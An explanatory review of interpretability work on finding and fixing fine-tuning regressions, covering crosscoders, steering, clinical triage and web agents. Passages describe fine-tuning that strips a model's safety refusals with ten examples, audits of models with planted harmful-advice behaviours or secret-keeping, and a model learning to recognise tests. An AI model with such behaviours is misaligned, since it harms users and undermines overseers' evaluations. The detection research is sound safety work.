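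Zheng and colleagues then trained the damaged model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, so the retraining couldn't supply the test answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of fine-tuning. It would be expected to stay near zero if the facts were gone, so very little knowledge had been lost. They call such cases spurious forgetting, and attribute them to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task.

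They report a similar result for safety training. Ten fine-tuning examples lowered Llama 2 7B's score for refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch, whereas they could not teach it thousands of birthdays.

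Several existing methods are supposed to prevent forgetting. Zheng and colleagues compared them with a simple one of their own, which freezes the model's embeddings and bottom layers during fine-tuning. In every row below, accuracy on the new task is above 99%:

| Method | Accuracy on the old task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% |
| Gradient projection (avoids the direction of the early damage) | 13.3% |
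| EWC (penalises changes to important weights) | 13.5% |
| LAMOL (trains on old examples the model makes up) | 18.9% |
| Task vector (subtracts some of the early weight changes) | 22.6% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Freezing layers works best among the methods that need no old data, but it prevents less than two fifths of the loss. The best number of layers to freeze depends on the task. With Llama 3 8B, freezing three layers raised the average score on a series of eight tasks from 47.4 to 53.2. On a series of knowledge edits, the success rate was 62.5% without freezing, 51.5% with six layers frozen, and 70.9% with one layer frozen after the first batch of edits.

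### What hides an old fact

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues gave a more exact account of how facts become hidden. They also used invented people, but split the possible answers, such as hometowns, into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They trained a small transformer on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

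Recall of the facts about group A fell to 12%, partly recovered even though the training data never mentioned group A again, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among A's possible answers for 86% of the facts. Suppose someone in group A comes from Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 10 and Denver 6, both in A's half of the cities, and Leeds 5, in B's half (these figures are invented). If fine-tuning adds 7 to every city in B's half, Leeds has the highest score, 12, so the model answers wrongly even though it has kept the fact and still scores Boston above Denver.

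To test this, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact's scores into two parts:

change in scores = c + v

Here *c* is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and *v* is the part of the change specific to one fact. Subtracting *c* removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So the collapse comes from a shift common to all the old facts, and the lasting damage comes from small changes that differ from fact to fact.

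The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part of the vector that identifies an individual fact. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues show that the size *s* of the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ × γ_shared − s × γ_individual

where σ is the length of the individual part, and each γ measures how much the shared or individual part favours the right answers to the *new* facts. Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts point to wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new people, γ_individual is positive, the shift gets in the way of the new answers, and training reverses it. The old facts become readable again as a side effect.

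A pretrained model gave a more mixed result. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 old ones, which started at 87%. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they were about real products and their makers, recall never recovered. One possible explanation is that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping the model and training doesn't reverse it. The two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs further tests.

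Their repair compares each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

W_edited = W_after − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is the column-times-row pattern that accounts for the most of ΔW. Removing it from all 112 matrices in the transformer layers took away about 15% of a typical update, measured by squared size. This largely eliminated the collapse and restored most of the old facts that training on real products had hidden. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

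The edit also lowers recall of the new facts, so it could just be undoing the fine-tuning. To check, Palit and colleagues compared models with equal accuracy on the new facts, and the edited model still recalled more of the old ones. But the edit doesn't stop the slower damage. In the simplified model, blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the collapse but didn't improve final recall of the old facts (45% with the block, 51% without). Repeating 16 of 128 old facts in every batch raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

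### How a crosscoder compares two models

Both groups knew which facts to check. An engineer who has only noticed that a model got worse needs a way to search for changes without knowing what they are. The crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model at the same layer, on the same text, and computes a single strength for each feature *j*:

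f_j = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_ft · h_ft + b)

The vectors *h* are the two models' activations, the vectors *e* and the number *b* are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, d_base and d_ft, which describe what it contributes to each model. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation by adding up that model's decoder vectors, weighted by the shared strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

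½ (base error) + ½ (fine-tuned error) + μ × Σ f_j (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

The last term penalises features for being active and for having long decoder vectors, and μ sets the size of the penalty.

If only one model uses a feature, the other model's decoder vector should shrink to almost nothing. The comparison therefore relies on relative length:

r_j = ½ × (1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖))

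A crosscoder gives each feature two vectors, one for each model, and their relative lengths can be scored from 0 to 1. Two vectors of length 2 score 0.5, so the feature counts as shared. If the base vector has length 0.1 and the fine-tuned one has length 2, the score is 0.975, and the feature appears to belong to the fine-tuned model alone. Reversing the lengths gives 0.025, which marks a base-only feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify features as shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to one model if they score below 0.1 or above 0.9. An ability lost in fine-tuning should presumably leave traces among the base-only features.

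### When a shared feature looks new

Minder and colleagues found that this sorting is often wrong, because the penalty on decoder length can make a shared feature look as though it belongs to only one model.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is strong in the fine-tuned model and weak but present in the base model. If keeping a short base vector would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.3 but add 0.4 to the penalty, training sets that vector to zero. The feature then looks new, and its weak counterpart in the base model stays in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

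Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is 3 and both decoder vectors have length 1. With one shared feature, the sparsity penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, ignoring μ. The crosscoder could instead learn a separate feature for each model, and the penalty would still be 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so their training loss is the same. An engineer looking at the second version would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had deleted one concept and created another.

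Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length. During training, it keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, up to an average of *k* per input, and sets the others to zero. Training no longer penalises a short base vector, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the decoupling example, a shared feature takes up one of the *k* places instead of two, so training favours it over two separate features.

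Minder and colleagues compared the original crosscoder with the BatchTopK version on Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. They tested each supposedly chat-only feature by measuring how much it helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK version's passed.

They also checked whether the features affect what the model writes. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from their usual values. For the first few words of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest *r* closed 50% of this gap, compared with 6% for the other half. The original crosscoder's ranking by *r* didn't separate useful features from useless ones.

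Even the improved crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. Its features together closed 78% of the gap for those first words but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations it did not reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference as its features did. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would help explain why forgetting can be so sudden and easy to reverse. Damage to a long calculation, however, may well appear later in the response, where the crosscoder works less well.

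Debugging lost abilities raises two further problems. Minder and colleagues concentrated on what chat training added and left the base-only features largely unexplored. They also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now appears on different inputs. The same problem should arise in reverse. A base-only feature could stand for something the fine-tuned model has lost or something it still represents but no longer uses on those inputs, and an engineer needs to know which.

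### Small changes and unrelated models

BatchTopK crosscoders still tend to overlook small changes. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may alter only a few weak features, and a crosscoder with limited places spends them on the strong features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the *difference* between the two activations:

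‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_ft − d_base)‖²

Only features outside a reserved shared group may contribute to this sum. To make the difference easier to detect, they also collected answers to 200,000 ordinary prompts, half from each model, and ran both models on all of them.

The researchers tested this on ten models with planted behaviours. Six had been trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, two had been trained on false facts, one had been trained to keep a word secret, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A method succeeded on a model if one of its top three features was most active on text that matched the planted behaviour and steering with that feature had a matching effect. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design that reserves some features for shared concepts succeeded on six, and the BatchTopK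 crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them). Six of the ten models are variations on one experiment, so the test covers a narrower range of behaviours than the number of models suggests.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an exact copy of itself. As expected for identical models, every feature outside the shared group had nearly equal decoder lengths in both.

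The Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that trains no dictionary of features, did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder. It applies the logit lens and Patchscopes to the difference between the two models' activations, and an AI agent questions the models to refine its guess about what changed. Kassem and colleagues gave Delta-Crosscoder's output to GPT-5.2, asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, and compared the scores with the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens. The scores were similar for harmful advice and false facts, both methods scored perfectly on the secret word, and the simpler method did better on the liking for cats. The two evaluations followed different procedures, so small differences mean little. Delta-Crosscoder needs no agent and produces features that engineers can use for steering, but it needs about 200 million tokens of training data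 for each comparison.

Engineers sometimes want to compare models that don't share an origin, for example when a new model replaces an old one and does worse at some task. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces Dedicated Feature Crosscoders for such comparisons. These divide features in advance into three groups, one for each model and one shared by both. For a feature reserved for one model, the other model's decoder vector is fixed at exactly zero. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, Dedicated Feature Crosscoders found more of the 102 than standard crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives.

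On real models, it found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. A standard crosscoder found only a broad, less exclusive version of the Qwen feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that false alarms are acceptable in a safety audit because missing something is worse. An engineer looking for the cause of one failure may not accept them, since each one takes time to rule out.

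### Little of this evidence concerns lost abilities

None of the crosscoder studies discussed here starts with a benchmark score that fell after fine-tuning and traces the fall to a feature. All of Delta-Crosscoder's test models have behaviours that researchers planted. Dedicated Feature Crosscoders found political leanings and a refusal, and Minder and colleagues found features for things like refusals, false statements by users and questions about the model's own feelings. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that was to follow how the model came to recognise tests.

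The evidence about lost abilities comes from work on spurious forgetting, which didn't use crosscoders and mostly concerns recall of invented facts. The OLMo experiment comes closest to what an engineer would want, because Palit and colleagues compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, identified a change, and restored old facts by removing it. But they caused the forgetting themselves, using new facts chosen so that their answers didn't overlap with the old answers.

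A more useful test would start from an unintended regression. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in a row, accuracy on some earlier tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded. Researchers could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints just before and after such a drop, use steering to restore the features found only in the earlier one, and count how many answers this corrects and how many it makes wrong.

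### From the changed feature to the training data

Once developers know which feature changed, they usually prefer to correct the data and train again, so they also need to find which data changed it. Training-data attribution ranks training examples by how much each one seems to have contributed to a behaviour.

Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2, which picked up a harmful behaviour during preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The company ranked the training pairs with several methods. For each method, it removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. It then repeated the training from the same starting point and compared the results with a run on the unchanged data. Retraining makes this a causal test, since a ranking alone shows only which examples look relevant.

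Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) diagnoses problems before training. Goodfire says it can accurately predict from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen or suppress, trace them to the responsible data, and change the data to prevent the unwanted ones. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, Goodfire could change one component at a time and measure the effect against the official models because OLMo's training pipeline is openly available. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose developer publishes only the final weights.

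The OLMo 2 case, too, concerns an unwanted behaviour, and lost abilities may be harder to attribute. Harmful behaviour can come from examples that display it, but an ability can disappear because the new data contain nothing that exercises it, and ranking the existing examples will not reveal what is missing. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the collapse happened because all the new answers came from one half of the possible answers, and drawing them from both halves prevented it. No single new person caused the collapse, so an attribution method would have to detect a property of the whole dataset.

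The ordinary method needs no access to activations. Developers test the saved checkpoints to find when the score fell, then repeat the training with one data source left out each time. With ten sources, that takes ten more runs, and testing every pair of sources would take another 45. This measures the ability they care about directly, and they can run their other benchmarks on the same models to see what each removal breaks. The method works whether or not anyone understands the mechanism, but it takes a lot of compute for large models, and it identifies only a whole source, whereas attribution might identify particular examples.

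Developers can also misjudge the damage if they test too few checkpoints. In one of Palit and colleagues' small models, recall of the old facts was 53% at step 30, later recovered to 93%, and then fell to 75%, so a single test could make the damage look severe or almost absent. Developers can add Zheng and colleagues' recovery test, which takes little compute. If brief training on some old examples restores the answers to others, they can mix a little old data into the next run and may not need to search for a cause.

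Model diffing and attribution could reduce the number of training runs by suggesting which data source to remove first. They can't replace those runs, because Goodfire tested its own rankings by changing the data and training again.

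## Tests of internal repair in clinical triage and web browsing

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on short questions with one right answer, such as sums, capitals and invented birthdays. Two 2026 studies tried internal repairs on tasks closer to real work. In one, a model had to spot patients who needed urgent help, and in the other it had to navigate live websites. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and counted what the repairs broke as well as what they fixed.

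### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 messages and notes about patients. Physicians had labelled 144 as hazards, such as drug interactions and overdoses, and the other 256 as benign. The model had to say whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

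The researchers then trained linear probes on Qwen's activations to separate hazards from benign cases. They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, reached 0.982.

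Accuracy is the fairest way to compare the probe with Qwen's answers. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly and Qwen classified 70% correctly. This gap is large, but smaller than the 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report between the model's internal representations and its outputs. They subtract 45% from 98%, but the two figures are different measures, and the 45% ignores the benign cases. The probe made only 15 errors, so even if all of them were among the 79 hazards Qwen missed, the probe detected at least 64 of those hazards.

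The experimenters then tried to get the model to act on this information. One method used a second model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that users can turn up or down. They adjusted the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and set 20 hazard-related features to their average values on detected hazards. They also steered Qwen at layers 22 and 23, using the difference between its average activations on detected and missed hazards, scaled to length 1. They call the SAE method activation patching and the difference vector a "truthfulness separator vector", but both methods are ordinary steering at the last token.

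| Repair | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
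| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The best vector raised the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80, but left 76% of the misses uncorrected. The experiments are too weak to support Basu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap may be a fundamental limit on repairs made while a model runs.

### Problems with the triage evidence

The program probably counted many detected hazards as misses, because it didn't recognize phrases Qwen often used, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version of the program found that Qwen had detected 105 hazards (73%), which would remove about 40 of the 79 misses. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the repair results, because the same program scored the replies before and after. But a vector that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would count as a fix. The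 vectors also came from comparing "detected" with "missed" cases, so they may partly encode a style of wording.

Steerling could hardly do the task even before any concepts were switched off. In the physician-written cases, it flagged 36% of the hazards and 24% of the benign cases. With random concepts switched off, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously detected, so its second answer barely depended on its first. The baseline replies were randomly sampled, so running the unedited model twice might have changed nearly as many answers, but the paper doesn't list that control among its conditions.

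The SAE was trained on very little data. It had 62,662 token activations for 16,384 features, fewer than four per feature, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is hardly sparse. Oddly, no output changed in any condition, even when the researchers doubled the feature values or used random features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But passing the residual stream through an imperfect SAE would usually change at least a few answers, so it would be worth ruling out a software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model.

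At strength 1, the layer 23 steering vector did no better than a random one. It fixed five and broke five, while the random vector fixed seven and broke seven. At strength 5, the layer 23 vector had a net gain of 10 hazards, compared with a net loss of 6 for the random vector. The experimenters ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10, the strength used for the headline result, but the comparison at strength 5 suggests that the effect is real.

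The size of the effect is less certain, because the vector was built from the same 144 hazards it was tested on. The fixes and breaks also cover only hazards, so a vector that made Qwen more likely to flag any message would score well. Without steering, Qwen correctly cleared 216 benign cases. If steering turned 15 of those (7%) into false alarms, overall accuracy would not improve, although in triage a missed hazard is usually worse than a false alarm.

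The probe's near-perfect score should also be discounted somewhat. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that recognized only which collection a case came from would get an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better, so it must have used other information too. But it already scored 0.96 using an average over all the message's tokens at layer 0, where the model has done little processing. Much of the signal may therefore come from the words in the message rather than from any judgement by the model that the patient is in danger. Testing the probe separately within each collection would help distinguish these explanations.

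### A web agent that invents page elements

In a web agent, a language model chooses an action on a web page, sees the result, and chooses again. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied Qwen in this role in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, and a list of available actions. Across 300 tasks, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked "Shop".

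In failed steps, the logit lens showed words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" leading the predictions in the last quarter of the layers. These are sensible things to look for on a website, but they weren't available on that page. The model seems to have settled on a general plan without fitting it to the page. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict whether the agent would invent an action, with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything.

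Aghzal and colleagues then steered along a probe's direction, pushing activations towards the side it associated with valid actions. This worked best at layer 17, at the point where the agent starts to name the page element:

| Steering strength | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 96.9% |

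If these rates held for the whole dataset, steering at strength 40 would fix 278 of the 326 invented actions in every 1,000 and break 47 of the 674 valid ones. The valid share would rise from 67% to about 91%, a much bigger gain than any in the triage study. The gain could easily be smaller in practice, because the percentages imply a test on only about 41 invented actions, and 40 is the strength that did best in that test.

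An action counts as "fixed" if it appears on the list, so an agent that clicked a random link would pass. An engineer therefore can't tell from the fix rate whether the steered agent would find the Tesla.

### Checking the action against the list

The researchers defined an invented action as one that isn't on the list, which ordinary software can check directly. If the agent names an unlisted element, the software can reject the action and ask again. It can also have the agent answer with the number of a listed action, or block every token that wouldn't lead to a listed element. Blocking tokens would fix 100% of invented elements and break none, compared with 85% and 7% for steering under the same definition, and it requires no access to activations.

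Aghzal and colleagues don't test these options. Neither forcing the agent to choose from the list nor steering it would necessarily make it choose well, since an agent that wants a search box on a page without one still needs another plan. A fair comparison would count how many tasks the agent completes with steering, with a check and a second attempt, and with both. The study was meant to explain the failure, and a failure that software can label automatically is convenient for that. But steering would be more useful in a task like triage, where nobody has a list of correct answers to check against.

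### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

A larger comparison asked whether internal methods can compete with the usual ones. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of Gemma 2. They tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, and how well it could make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points, which they combined as

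score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so a method can't succeed by making the model produce incoherent text about bridges.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning of activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small adapter) | not tested | 0.615 |
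| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as a probe did, which is another reason to be careful about treating a high AUROC as evidence of what a model knows.

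The prompting score seems reliable. *AxBench* reports about 1.07 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) got 1.079 when it repeated the test. The SAE score is more open to dispute because *AxBench* took its concepts from automatic labels for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the low result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features differently, by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. With the 50 best matches from each forum, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score on several forums but fell short of prompting. This is good evidence against the claim that SAE features can't steer. It is less helpful for debugging, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good feature, whereas an engineer starts with a failure and may not find a good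 feature for it. They themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production.

Other new methods also improve on the 2025 results. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimizes the feature values for each case. Its method beat rival steering methods on five of six kinds of answer, though sometimes by tiny margins (1.399 against 1.389 on one).

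*AxBench* tests whether a method can make a model mention something, which a prompt can request directly. Asking a model to be right is less effective. For example, the web agent's prompt prohibited actions outside the list in capital letters, but a third of the agent's actions were still outside it. Steering achieved an improvement that the instruction hadn't. However, Orgad and colleagues want interpretability-based repairs to beat both prompting and fine-tuning without harming other abilities, and neither the triage study nor the web study compares its repairs with fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues tried adding a safety reminder to Steerling's prompt, but left it out of their main comparison.

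### Why a readable signal may not lead to a repair

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes recognized planted errors, such as a wrong unit, with an AUROC above 0.91, even for types of error they hadn't seen in training. It claims only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, add a mathematical objection to studies that probe only a model's mistakes. Being able to read the right answer in those cases doesn't prove that the model discarded it when producing its output. If there are only two possible answers, for instance, the right one can be inferred from the wrong output alone.

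The timing of steering also matters. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors in medical answers. One of its probes distinguished correct answers from a type of failure 81.5% of the time, yet steering raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and stronger steering lowered it by 3.8. Probes did much better at the end of the response than at the end of the prompt (71.6% against 54.4%), so the failure seems to have developed while the model was writing. A vector fixed in advance is poorly suited to correcting such a failure. The web agent's error, by contrast, occurred within the next few tokens. Steering right before them fixed 85% of invented actions, while steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5%. This may largely explain why steering worked so well for the web agent.

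In other cases the computation is too spread out to repair in one place. Earlier work had traced a different kind of hallucination to MLPs outweighing attention, so Aghzal and colleagues tried strengthening attention heads and weakening MLPs in the web agent. The best of dozens of combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Targeting the ten heads that had mattered most in single-head tests, along with three MLPs, fixed 4.4% and broke 3.5%. This second intervention would make the agent worse overall, because the agent takes about twice as many valid actions as invented ones.

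The single-component tests had been misleading. Multiplying one MLP's output by ten turned valid actions into invalid ones, but the results were meaningless strings of characters, whereas the agent's natural errors look like "Search make, model, or keyword". Causing an error by breaking a component doesn't show that the component causes the errors people want to fix.

The agent also drew on different parts of the prompt at different steps. When the researchers scrambled the action list, the agent could often still name a valid element by copying it from its own history, if it had used that element earlier. The researchers also had difficulty building matched pairs of prompts for patching. Removing the action the agent had chosen led it to invent one in only 38% of cases, and by the next step the agent was usually choosing different elements in the two runs. Prompts in a typical patching experiment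 differ by one word, such as "France" in one and "Italy" in the other, but two steps from a browsing session may have almost nothing in common.

Even a steering vector that works may depend on one prompt format. When Aghzal and colleagues replaced the action list, written in a data format called JSON, with a numbered list, and asked for replies in the new style, the same vector fixed 58.1% of invented actions, down from 85.4%, and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. So its effect depended partly on formatting details that an engineer might change at any time. Retraining the probe for each new format would be easy here because software can label the actions, but it would be expensive if physicians had to label them.

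The same repair may not suit every error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, replacing the faulty earlier value worked best for unit errors, but did more harm than good when the model had taken a percentage of the wrong amount. Choosing the right repair would require another classifier to identify the type of error, and the paper doesn't yet have one.

For triage, Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This avoids most of these problems, because an alarm only has to classify the message correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information. The alarm would need testing on many more real messages, since only 12 of the 200 in the study contained a hazard. It should also have to outperform a simple classifier that uses only the text.

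## How often a diagnosis becomes an engineering fix

Nobody has measured how often a diagnosis made by examining a model's internals leads to a repair that engineers use, because no complete list of such diagnoses exists. Researchers seldom publish repairs that didn't work, which would make any estimate too high, but companies also seldom explain what they changed in a model or why, which would make it too low. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

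Deciding which repairs should count is also hard. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. Many working repairs may not meet this definition. For example, someone could have suggested training on running sums without looking at activations.

### What surveys and citations show

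*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to measure the influence of interpretability research. The study covers every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, plus the papers that these cite or that cite them, 185,384 in all. It also includes a spring 2024 survey of 138 people in language processing, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

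Of the 138 survey respondents, 133 considered interpretability and analysis research important. The most common reason, which 90% gave, was that it helps people understand what models can and can't do. Only half mentioned improving what models can do. 72% called the research very important for work on bias, and 63% for work on reasoning. But 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, the worst result among the five areas in the survey. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others did.

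The survey is better evidence about researchers than about engineers. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one respondent was a non-researcher working in industry. Among respondents outside the field, 60% said they had gotten research ideas from interpretability. This shows that the ideas have spread beyond the field, but not that anyone has used them to repair a model.

Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside interpretability and analysis research that the search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the field's ten most-cited papers. More than a third proposed a new method, which is good evidence that some researchers outside the field build on its work.

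The study by Mosbach and colleagues is weaker evidence that diagnoses lead to fixes. They judged papers by their titles and abstracts, which don't usually show whether a finding led to the method or whether anyone adopted it. They also define interpretability broadly, as any work that aims to better understand how language systems behave. One of their examples of influence is a group of bias-reduction methods that cite datasets of stereotypes, which can be built without looking inside a model. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that findings about how models work probably don't drive the most influential research, even though that research often cites them.

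Their starting set also excludes the big machine-learning conferences and the blog posts where Anthropic and others have published much of their work on model internals. The set ends in 2023, so it misses most of the repairs described so far.

A second figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the submissions were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The other 78.2% did not necessarily lead to fixes, because a reviewer can be satisfied with a concrete proposal that nobody has tried. The figure also rises with the number of reviewers per paper. If three reviewers judged each paper independently, they would each have to object to only about 8% of papers to produce it. But people who submit to such a workshop are presumably trying to be practical, so a random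 selection of interpretability papers would probably do worse.

Orgad and colleagues describe their own examples of success as "a relatively small fraction of the broader literature", without giving a count. One example involves the design of a new model, Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, rather than the repair of a finished one. Researchers had found that transformers contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Earlier models of Mamba's type had no such mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues say the finding about induction heads directly influenced how Mamba selects the information it keeps.

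### What the applied papers claim

Zhang and colleagues survey work that applies interpretability. The claimed improvements in capability include keeping a multilingual model in the right language, rewriting facts, protecting old knowledge during new training, and making a model reason for longer. In some of the work on efficient training, researchers locate the neurons that matter for a task and fine-tune only those, in one case 0.1% of the total. Zhang and colleagues say these methods often match or exceed full fine-tuning.

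The survey gives no effect sizes for any of these claims and doesn't record how many papers compared a repair with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show how often an internal method was the better choice.

It does allow a rough count of an earlier step. For each paper, Zhang and colleagues list the main method for locating a mechanism and the main method, if any, for changing the model's behaviour. They rate two locating methods as strong causal evidence: patching or removing components, and tracing circuits. Their entries on capabilities divide as follows:

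| Area | Papers | Also change the model | Change it after strong causal localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 32 | 21 | 13 |
| Multiple languages | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 35 | 29 | 8 |
| Total | 88 | 69 | 21 |

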